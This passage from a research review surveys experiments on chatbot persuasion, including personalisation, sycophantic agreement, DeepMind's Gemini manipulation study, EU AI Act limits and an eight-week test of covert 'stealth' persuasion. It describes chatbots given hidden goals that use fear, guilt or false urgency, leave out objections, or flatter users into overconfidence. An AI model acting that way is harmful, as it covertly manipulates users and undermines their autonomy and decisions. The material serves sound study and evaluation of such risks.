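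The chatbots without personalisation could still respond to what people told them. A participant who cared about cost could say so and get an answer about cost. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of knowing something about the person in advance. That value may be small because a chatbot can learn much of the same information by talking to them.

Other researchers define personalisation differently. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), another study of debates with a language model, the model's basic instructions already included the user's initial opinion, which Hackenburg and colleagues count as personalisation. The "personalized" version added demographic details and personality traits. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, counts the conversations about conspiracy theories as personalised because the chatbot addressed each person's own theory. Those conversations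 reduced belief considerably, but the reduction is the effect of the whole conversation, not of tailoring it.

### Appeals to a person's moral values

Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, tailored arguments to people's values instead of their demographics. Their 2,877 American participants answered a questionnaire about how much importance they give to five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. GPT-4o then argued for transgender rights to about half of them, with instructions to appeal to each person's main concerns. The others had no conversation.

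The conversation raised warmth towards transgender people by 4 to 5 points out of 100. A week later, the estimates ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 points, depending on the statistical adjustments, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. Even the immediate effect is uncertain, because 12.2% of the conversation group dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Under the most unfavourable assumption about who dropped out, the immediate effect would be a 2-point loss of warmth (the lower Lee bound).

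No group talked to a chatbot that ignored their values, so the experiment can't show whether tailoring made any difference. In the transcripts, GPT-4o also tailored its arguments only partly. It emphasised fairness most in about nine conversations out of ten, whatever the person valued. It used both of a person's top two concerns in 36% of conversations and neither in 16%.

Among people who talked to the chatbot, warmth rose 4.8 points more when the chatbot used both of their top two concerns than when it used neither. The researchers controlled for initial warmth, ideology and several other factors, but did not assign the degree of matching at random, so the difference may have another cause. For example, a person who begins by saying that everyone deserves equal treatment invites an argument about fairness, and may also be easier to persuade than someone who begins with an objection.

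### Why the results seem to conflict

Most of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are side by side.

| Study | What the model used | Compared with | Result of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Ideology | Messages for the opposite ideology | Higher ratings and donations |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine personal details | Generic message | 1.4 points lower (not significant) |
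| Argyle and colleagues | Demographic details and politics | Generic message | No significant difference |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six personal details | GPT-4 without the details | Odds 49% higher (not significant) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with personal details | Same chatbot without them | 0.43 points higher |
| Crabtree and colleagues | Moral values | No conversation | Not measured separately |

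Among the studies that compared a tailored AI with an untailored version of the same AI, only the largest found a significant benefit from tailoring, and it was small. The AI's instructions may also matter. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to conceal that it knew anything about the reader, and Argyle and colleagues told it not to mention personal details. The assistant in Yazan and colleagues' flood study openly referred to people's jobs and hobbies, which made it less persuasive when its tone was neutral. No study here varied only whether users noticed the tailoring, so researchers can't yet say how much that affects the results.

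All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at predicting what will convince a given person. But simulated users are a poor way to test this. In one experiment described in the survey of persuasion studies, simulations of users predicted that personalised chatbots would greatly increase environmentally friendly behaviour, but real participants who used them showed no significant difference from those who used chatbots without personalisation.

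These experiments also provide little evidence about chatbots that adapt their length or style. Most of them used personal information to choose arguments, and even where a model was free to change its tone, nobody measured the effect of tone separately. Hackenburg and Margetts asked for about 200 words from every version, and GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of the debates. In a direct test, researchers would write the same arguments in a terse and a detailed style, find out which style each person prefers, and then assign the styles at random. If each version were more persuasive to the people who prefer it, matching the style would have an effect of its own.

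### Chatbots that oppose or agree

In the experiments so far, the chatbot adapted its arguments to the user but still tried to persuade them. In some, the side it took also depended on the user. Argyle and colleagues' model argued against each person's initial view, as did the chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). A sycophantic chatbot instead agrees with the user, and *LLMs are ideological chameleons* (2026), a study of Brazilian politics, calls the result "personalized echo chambers".

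In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, 83 students discussed with a chatbot whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. After talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 33% after one that always agreed and 31% after one that gave both sides.

The researchers sorted each opinion into "supporting", "opposing" or "no clear stance", and counted any move between these categories as a change. They counted going from agreeing to being unsure the same as reversing a view, and didn't count changes within a category, such as going from mild agreement to complete certainty. The similar figures for the agreeing and balanced chatbots therefore don't show that the chatbot's agreement had no effect.

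After talking to the chatbot, each participant discussed the question with a member of the research team, who posed as an ordinary discussion partner and disagreed with them at first. Participants who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of the exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the disagreeing one. The agreeing chatbot did not seem to make participants more combative, and they may have picked up its manner. But the statistical test overstates how certain the difference is, because it treated all 502 exchanges as independent even though each person contributed about six.

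Participants also trusted the disagreeing chatbot least, rating it 4.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.2 for the agreeing chatbot and 5.5 for the balanced one. It opposed whatever the participant said, so if someone adopted its view, it switched sides. One participant called it unreliable for this reason. The design may have reduced trust in a way that a chatbot with a consistent opposing view would not.

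### Reinforcement that a count of sides misses

Suppose three people rate free buses on a scale from −50 (completely against) to 50 (completely in favour). An agreeing chatbot raises each person's rating by 15 points, and an opposing chatbot lowers it by 15 points.

| Before | After the agreeing chatbot | After the opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | −5 |
| 20 | 35 | 5 |
| 30 | 45 | 15 |

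Both chatbots have shifted everyone's opinion by the same amount. But a study that counts how many people switched sides will find one among the three who talked to the opposing chatbot and none among those who talked to the agreeing one.

An average can hide reinforcement as well. If an agreeing chatbot moves one person from 20 to 35 and another from −20 to −35, their average opinion is 0 both before and after the conversation, although the gap between them has grown from 40 points to 70. To detect this, researchers can measure the change in extremity, which is the distance from the middle of the scale:

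change in extremity = | after | − | before |

Here the measure is 15 for both people. Studies that use it need a control group, because regression to the mean can cancel out a real increase. It also misses someone who moves from 20 to −20, so studies should also count how many people changed sides. They should ask about certainty separately, because a person can become much surer of a moderate opinion without changing it.

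### Experiments with agreeing chatbots

Rathje and colleagues (2025) measured these outcomes and state the result in their title, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Cheng and colleagues studied AI that fully affirms the user. According to the summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), it made people more inclined to justify themselves, less willing to repair their relationships, and more trusting of the AI. Someone already sure that a quarrel was a friend's fault could show all three effects without changing their mind about who was to blame.

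Ordinary chatbots tend to agree with users, which makes them a poor control. If a default chatbot and a more flattering one both raised people's certainty by 5 points, a study that compared only the two would find no effect. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing both a baseline chatbot and a more sycophantic one with a separate control condition. It also records how certain people are of the answer they lean towards, which can change even when their decision does not.

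A task with a right answer can show whether added confidence is justified. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a rule and rated how likely their guess was to be correct. Some received feedback that confirmed their guess, some received feedback that could disprove it, and others used a default chatbot. If people who never find the rule become more confident after confirming feedback, the chatbot has made them more certain of a wrong answer. The same rise in confidence would be harder to judge on a question such as whether buses should be free.

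Studies of agreement also mix content with presentation. The agreeing chatbot in the student study told people it completely agreed with them and then gave another argument for their view. If they became surer, the cause may have been the new argument or just the approval. A factorial experiment could separate the two by having a chatbot either praise the user's view or respond neutrally, and then give either one-sided or balanced arguments. If praise made people surer even when the arguments were balanced, they would be gaining confidence from something that isn't evidence for their view.

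## Evaluations that look for manipulation directly

A change of opinion alone does not show manipulation, so researchers have to look for other evidence. Which evidence counts depends on how to define manipulation, which philosophers disagree about.

### Accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Their longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), discusses advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers. Such practices can cost people money, but they consider the loss of autonomy, or control over one's own decisions, the deeper harm.

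In Robert Noggle's account, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* summarizes it, manipulation induces a "faulty mental state" in the target. Examples would be a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. On this view the influence does not have to be hidden, because people can know that a salesperson is playing on their guilt and still feel guilty.

Michael Klenk also rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden. He describes manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a certain result and doesn't care whether the method shows the other person good reasons for it. A campaigner who uses whichever slogan tests best would be manipulating voters, even if the slogan happened to be true and everyone recognised it as a slogan.

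El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, adapt these ideas to chatbots. They divide influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion, and persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, with deception as a special case of manipulation. In their definition, a chatbot's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

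- It is likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour.
- It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
- It is likely to undermine the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making.

The definition doesn't require that the manipulation be intended or that it succeed, which makes it easier to apply to a machine. It covers influence that people don't notice and emotions that they do notice but that override their better judgement. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that manipulation and rational persuasion are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound research on exercise and shame a client about their body in the same conversation.

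### One short answer, judged four ways

Suppose a chatbot notices that a user writes tersely, and answers the question about free buses with one reason in favour and no objections. It might do this because terse users like short replies, and this reason happened to be the one it kept. Or it might have learned that terse users agree more often when it leaves out the objections. In a third version, it has learned the same thing, but the user sees a notice of this under the reply. The four accounts would probably apply to these versions as follows.

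| Version | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Carelessness (Klenk) | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortens for convenience, no notice | Not manipulation, since it exploits no weakness | Manipulation if the user comes to think there are no serious objections | Manipulation if nobody cared which reasons survived | Manipulation if the omission misleads |
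| Omits objections to win agreement, no notice | Manipulation | Manipulation if the user comes to think there are no serious objections | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Omits objections to win agreement, with notice | Not manipulation, since it is open | Manipulation if the user ignores the notice and is misled anyway | Manipulation | Depends on whether the notice works |

They agree most about the chatbot that secretly omits objections to persuade the user, but disagree about the one that shortens its answers for convenience, which is closest to how ordinary products adapt. Its developers may never have intended to influence anyone's view of buses, but the user may still end up with a one-sided view.

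The accounts also require different evidence. To test for hidden influence, researchers could tell half the users about the shortening and see whether it stops affecting their opinions. To test for a faulty mental state, they could ask users how strong the objections to free buses are and compare the answers with a fair summary. Carelessness depends on what the developers trained the system to achieve, so the developers' records would be more useful than a user study. To apply El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, researchers could start by reading the chatbot's replies.

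### Harm in the process and in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which lies in how a system influences someone, from the harm that results. Manipulation fails to respect a person's ability to decide for themselves, so on many accounts it does some harm even if the person ends up better off. A chatbot that used invented statistics to frighten a smoker into quitting would cause process harm. Other considerations, such as the smoker's health, may outweigh that harm.

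Rational persuasion can also lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by good arguments to serve a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

Developers can look for process harm before they release a model, because it shows in what the model writes. Outcome harm depends on whether a person changes their mind or behaviour, and whether the change is bad for them. A failed attempt at manipulation may not harm anyone. An exaggerated warning hardly damages the reasoning of a user who dismisses it, but a model that keeps giving such warnings will eventually reach someone who believes them.

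### Google DeepMind's evaluation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, measures both kinds of harm. It reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in total. Each study covered one topic (public policy, finance or health) in one country (the United Kingdom, the United States or India).

Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated a proposal, such as letting police in Britain use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

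The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups of roughly equal size. Two groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the proposal. In the "explicit steering" group, the researchers told Gemini to use specific manipulative cues. In the "non-explicit steering" group, they gave it the same kind of goal but did not tell it to use the cues, and they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The third group had no chatbot and turned over cards with one-sided arguments.

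Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser. They could also give up some or all of a cash bonus to support a campaign group, invest in their chosen strategy or try the supplement. They believed that their choices would affect the bonus, but the researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements.

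The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the paper's counts. "Changed sides" covers people who initially disagreed with the message, and "strengthened" covers those who were initially neutral or agreed with it.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy, changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
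| Policy, donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance, strengthened view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance, changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance, invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health, strengthened view | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health, changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health, paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Gemini had its largest effect in finance, where the odds that a person's view would strengthen were 4.8 times as high under explicit steering as with the cards. The odds were 1.5 times as high in policy and not significantly different in health. Under non-explicit steering, Gemini strengthened people's views on health less often than the cards did.

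People's stated beliefs changed more than their use of money. In policy, donations were 2 to 3 percentage points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. In finance, significantly more people invested their bonus after talking to Gemini. However, the bonus went into whichever strategy they had just chosen, so investing it is partly a sign of confidence. In health, the groups spent almost the same amount.

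Both measures of belief are crude. The first counts people who change sides, so it misses large moves that stop short of the midpoint. The second counts a view as strengthened only if it moves at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so it includes a move from 90 to 95 but not a larger one from 60 to 75.

Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The researchers pooled all three experimental groups, including people who saw only the cards, so this doesn't show that Gemini manipulates Indians more or less easily. Part of the difference may come from how people in each country use rating scales or spend a small bonus.

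### What the cards isolate

The cards were also one-sided, so one-sidedness alone can't explain Gemini's advantage over them. But the comparison leaves out whatever effect the cards had, so it doesn't measure Gemini's whole influence.

The six cards each person saw differed from the conversations in content as well as format, as did the fact list in the conspiracy experiments. Gemini's advantage may therefore come from better arguments, more of them, the chance to ask questions, or manipulation. In finance, where the effect was largest, the researchers suggest that talking to Gemini may have helped people understand the technical details. If so, that effect came partly from people learning about funds, which is closer to rational persuasion than to manipulation.

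Explicit versus non-explicit steering is a better comparison, since both groups talked to the same model with the same kinds of goals. Explicit steering did significantly better on 3 of the 12 outcomes, one in finance and two in health. On the other nine, the difference could be due to chance. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the manipulative cues, because only one group's instructions ruled out deception, and Gemini's arguments may also have differed between the groups.

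Neither comparison includes a chatbot with no hidden goal. To find out what manipulation adds, researchers could write one set of arguments and have the chatbot present it to two groups, adding an appeal to guilt for only one of them. A third group could talk to a chatbot that gave both sides.

Participants' ratings of Gemini give some indication of how well it hid its aim. After policy conversations with non-explicit steering, people gave an average of 3.7 out of 5 to the statement that the chatbot had offered a balanced and objective perspective. With explicit steering, the average was 3.5. Both are above the midpoint, even though Gemini had been instructed to argue one side. In health, where Gemini persuaded people least, the averages were only about 2.5. It's hard to say how badly people misjudged Gemini without ratings of a balanced chatbot, but many evidently didn't see that it was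 taking sides, which is the kind of ignorance that Susser and colleagues have in mind.

### Counting manipulative cues

To measure process harm, the researchers counted eight cues from El-Sayed and colleagues' work:

- appeals to fear, which exaggerate a danger or make one up
- appeals to guilt
- othering and maligning, which means blaming or disparaging an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
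- casting doubt on the user's own perception or memory
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Another language model read every reply from the policy conversations and marked the cues. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering, so a persuasive goal was enough to produce some cues.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* concludes that the frequency of cues does not consistently predict success. Explicit steering produced more than three times as many replies with cues, but its results in policy were nearly the same. Among people who began on the other side, 49% changed sides with explicit steering and 46% without it. Given the size of the groups, the true effect of explicit steering could be anything from a drop of about 3 points to a rise of about 10. This is good evidence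 that using more cues doesn't make a chatbot much more persuasive, but it doesn't show that cues have no effect.

The conclusion also rests on policy alone, because the researchers had checked the model that marked cues only on that subject. In health, explicit steering made people more likely to change sides (55% compared with 41%), but the researchers didn't count cues there, so it isn't known whether cues caused the difference.

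The correlations between individual cues and opinion change, described earlier, can't establish that the cues caused the change because the researchers did not assign the cues at random. They also tested many combinations of cue and outcome without correcting for the number of tests.

How often Gemini used the cues is uncertain. On clear examples labelled by experts, the marking model was right 95% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of it had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. People also found the task difficult. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the marking model and −0.05 with laypeople. If experts and laypeople can't agree on whether a reply appeals to fear, the figure of 8.8% depends a good deal on who marks the replies.

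The list matters even more for a chatbot that adapts its style, because none of the eight cues covers leaving something out. A chatbot that gave terse users only the reasons in favour of free buses could score zero on all of them, as could one that flattered its users or agreed with everything they wrote. The researchers chose the eight because outside experts considered them the most important threats to people's ability to deliberate. A low count suggests that a chatbot avoids those threats, but it doesn't measure selective shortening.

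### Benchmarks and simulated users

Studies with thousands of participants are slow and expensive, so developers also use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests that need no human participants. DarkBench sends a model single prompts and looks for manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy and tricks to keep people using a product. MACHIAVELLI tests for deception, manipulation and power-seeking. PersuSafety tests whether a model refuses to help with unethical persuasion. OpenDeception simulates whole conversations, with a model playing the user.

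Alongside the human studies, the Google DeepMind researchers ran a simulation in which they told a language model to play a participant with high or low expertise and high or low resistance to advice. A resistant expert, for instance, believed the assistant knew no more than they did and challenged its suggestions. The table shows the share of Gemini's replies on policy that contained a manipulative cue.

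| Gemini's instructions | Human participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Non-explicit steering | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the participant decide | Not tested | 1.9% |

The simulation ranked the two kinds of steering correctly, but its rates were more than twice those found with real participants. The researchers think the simulated participants interacted differently from real ones. For example, a simulated user who keeps objecting may draw more pressure from the model than a paid participant who wants to finish. A developer who uses simulated users to check whether a model's rate stays below a limit could therefore get the wrong answer, even if the same test ranks models correctly.

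The last row is the simulation's most useful result, and the human studies have nothing comparable. Gemini rarely used the cues when its task was to help the participant decide. Giving it a hidden goal, with no instruction to manipulate, raised the rate more than tenfold. If the simulated users behaved alike in both conditions, the goal must have caused most of that increase, even if the exact rates would differ with real people.

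Simulated users are much less informative about outcomes. When one reports a change of opinion, a language model has written a sentence that fits its role, and no person's belief has changed. The failed prediction about environmentally friendly behaviour, mentioned earlier, shows the risk of relying on such reports.

A benchmark for style adaptation could work without simulated opinions. Developers could repeatedly send a chatbot terse and wordy versions of the same disputed question and count the reasons on each side in its answers. If the answers to the terse version left out more objections than supporting reasons, the shortening would be lopsided, as in the example of four arguments on each side. This test would show what users receive, but researchers would still need human participants to find out what users conclude from it.

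### What EU law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI outright, but it sets a much higher bar than the definition by El-Sayed and colleagues. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025. In the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the Commission divides it into four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

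- Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

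The technique must also plausibly cause the distorted behaviour, which must in turn plausibly cause the harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

The Commission reads the word "purposefully" as including manipulation that no person intended. The ban therefore also covers a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learns them because the people who rate its answers approve of them. It does not cover merely incidental manipulation, provided the company has taken suitable precautions against likely significant harm.

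The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as being open about its aims, giving relevant and accurate information, and helping people judge it for themselves. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word, as the Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

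The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change its ban on manipulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that about a year after the ban on manipulation began to apply, no authority had announced any action under Article 5.

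### Whether style adaptation could break the law

The table applies the conditions to two chatbots that shorten their answers for terse users without saying so. One is on the market as a general assistant and leaves out the objections to free buses. The other gives advice on medicines and leaves out a warning about a painkiller.

| Condition | Free buses | Painkiller |
|---|---|---|
| On the market or in use | Met | Met |
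| Prohibited technique | Doubtful if the shortening is for convenience, more likely if the system learned it in order to win agreement | The same |
| Decision distorted | Hard to show for a small change of opinion | Plausible if the user would not have taken the drug after reading the warning |
| Significant harm | Very unlikely | Likely if the drug is dangerous for that user |

An accurate answer might not protect the company, because the Commission draws on EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. Authorities would normally consider the effect on an average member of the group concerned, but they may consider a specific person where manipulation is tailored to individuals. That could matter for style adaptation, since an average user might receive the full answer while only terse users receive the short version.

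The condition on harm would rule out most disputes about opinions. The Commission says a technique can impair how people form opinions and beliefs, but the main types of harm it counts are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Wider harm to society can add to these. It also expects the effect on each individual to be material and significant. A chatbot that shifted millions of voters by one point each could change an election without seriously harming any one of them. The number of people affected is relevant under the guidelines, but it's doubtful that numbers alone would be enough.

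Experiments can't easily supply the missing evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that causing participants significant harm would be unethical, so the stakes in its experiments were a small bonus and an invented supplement. Authorities don't have to wait for harm to occur, because a reasonable likelihood is enough, but they would have to infer that likelihood from much milder effects. They would also need evidence that the technique had impaired people's decisions. The experiments on tone and length in earlier sections mostly found changes of a few points, which don't show that anyone's ability to decide was substantially reduced.

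Consumer law may be the more realistic option when a chatbot is selling something. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices does not require significant harm; authorities need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. It could cover a shopping assistant that left out a product's drawbacks for terse customers. But the directive protects people only as consumers, so it would not help someone who was given half the arguments about free buses.

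## Studies over weeks and in ordinary use

In most experiments so far, researchers paid people to discuss a topic and asked for their opinion again a few minutes later. In ordinary use, people choose their own topics and return to the same chatbot for weeks. The chatbot's influence could grow as they come to trust it and see the same point repeatedly, or it could shrink because disputed topics may rarely come up.

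### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled on a chatbot platform built for the study. The platform offered web search, file uploads and a voice mode, like ChatGPT or Claude. People who already used another chatbot could import a file of their preferences from it.

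For four weeks everyone used the ordinary version, for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- In the stealth group (1,422 people), the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.
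- In the control group (1,106 people), the chatbot had no such instruction.
- In the overt group (632 people), the chatbot also had no such instruction, but the final survey included one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

In the stealth instruction, the researchers told the chatbot to add one or two sentences for or against basic income to conversations that touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It could do so at most once per conversation, and only where the point fitted. Someone who asked how automation might affect their job could get an ordinary answer with a remark about basic income in it. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it bears on many everyday subjects. They paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

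In the final survey, 2,566 people rated three statements about basic income, talked to a separate chatbot and rated the statements again. That chatbot argued against the views of people in the overt group and discussed autumn with everyone else. The table shows how far each kind of persuasion moved people towards the chatbot's side, with 95% intervals where the researchers report them.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
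|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Yes or no to $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

One conversation moved opinions about ten times as far as eight weeks of occasional remarks. The stealth effect is statistically significant only because the researchers planned a one-sided test, which looks for movement in the expected direction. It would be borderline in a two-sided test. However, the interval for the yes-or-no question includes shifts of 3 percentage points, enough to decide a close referendum.

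The overt group gave their ratings straight after the conversation, while the stealth group might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small, so they don't know how much of the overt effect lasted. Roughly 40% of the British effects on political opinions remained after a month. If the overt effect faded as quickly, it would still be about 0.14 standard deviations by then, four times the stealth effect.

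### Why the effect was so small

Over the eight weeks, 40% of the stealth group had no conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. That share would have been higher if the researchers had not added an economic news story and a set of suggested questions to everyone's home screen after five weeks, when only a third had encountered the topic. Even with these additions, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

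A mention did not always amount to an argument for the assigned side. The chatbot often acknowledged the benefits of basic income before expressing doubts, for example. Among people who completed the final survey, assignment to the stealth group raised the share who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only people who heard such an argument, its average effect on them was the overall effect divided by that share:

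0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations

The researchers used unrounded numbers, so their published figure is 0.068. This is still only a fifth of the overt conversation's effect, so rare exposure explains only part of the gap.

The remarks were also brief. Sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. But people who saw the chatbot argue its side saw this in about 2.7 conversations on average, for a total of roughly 150 words over eight weeks. By this crude count, they read about 70% as much on the subject as the overt group, yet their opinions moved a fifth as far. The count probably understates the overt conversation, where sentences that didn't name basic income could also argue about it. Overt participants could also raise objections and get answers, while a passing remark in a conversation about household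 bills doesn't invite a reply.

The effect may also have faded between remarks. The stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who, in the 24 hours before the final survey, had written something that could have prompted a remark, and 0.059 among those who had done so in the previous seven days. This comparison is only suggestive, because people selected themselves by what they talked about. The weekly surveys also fit this explanation, since they showed no detectable effect in any week and no clear growth over time.

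The researchers also tested whether more exposure had a larger effect. They replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opportunity to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Small nudges therefore did not seem to accumulate, at least at this rate.

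A weak model is unlikely to explain the result. The platform used DeepSeek V3.2 by default and offered Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, one persuasive conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

### When the topic does come up

In a side experiment on the same platform, Velez and colleagues avoided the problem of rare openings by paying participants to discuss social media with the chatbot during one week of the initial period. For a random half, the chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health and had instructions not to mention any harms unprompted. For the others, it gave a balanced account of benefits and harms.

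People with the one-sided chatbot ended up 0.168 standard deviations more favourable to social media than people with the balanced one. The difference was 0.101 three weeks later. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was about 0.03, which could be due to chance.

On individual questions, the one-sided group agreed less that heavy use harms young people's mental health (by 0.18 standard deviations) and that scientists consider social media harmful (by 0.19). The two groups hardly differed on whether social media helps people stay in touch with friends and family. Both chatbots had instructions to cover the benefits, but only one had instructions to cover the harms, so the groups differed on the subject that one chatbot left out. This looks like an effect of content, specifically the same kind of omission as when a short answer about free buses drops the objections.

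The one-sided chatbot did more than leave out harms, however. If a user mentioned one, it acknowledged it briefly and steered back to the benefits, and it could cite research that found little or no damage. Everyone talked to one of the two chatbots, so the experiment can't show whether the one-sided version reassured people or the balanced version worried them. The researchers had not registered a plan for this experiment in advance, which gave them more freedom in choosing what to report.

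### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

How much a chatbot influences political views depends partly on how often people raise politics with it. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users use them to search for information, according to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026). Few of their conversations are about politics.

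| Conversations | Subject | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, US, April and May 2026 | Politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| Claude, US, last week of September 2026 | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Claude, US, last week of September 2026 | Politics, policy or social issues of any kind | 5.75% |
| Claude, US, last week of September 2026 | Requests for a voting recommendation | 0.01% |
| Platform of Velez and colleagues, August and September 2026 | The midterm elections | 0.7% |

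The first row comes from Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of usage data that Anthropic published. The other Claude figures are Anthropic's own, which Velez and colleagues cite. The share of conversations about politics in the wider sense (5.75%) is about ten times the share about elections (0.51%) because it includes topics such as rent control and immigration law, which may have nothing to do with an election. At these rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would have 80 in eight weeks, of which an average of 0.4 would be about elections and 4.6 about politics in the wider sense.

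These averages are a poor guide to any one person's use, because some people discuss politics often and many never do. Claude's users may also differ from ChatGPT's, because business and homework are among the most common requests to Claude.

Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that held them later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of conversations that were political by about 20%. Nearly half of political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. Explanations may still influence opinions, because in the British experiments on political persuasion, chatbots that supplied facts persuaded people most.

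Velez and colleagues argue that people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be politically engaged, and so hard to sway. This is plausible for well-known issues, but even an engaged voter may have no opinion yet on a minor local race with little news coverage. Several voters told NPR that they use chatbots for such races. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the detail and tone of an answer had more effect on people with weak initial opinions.

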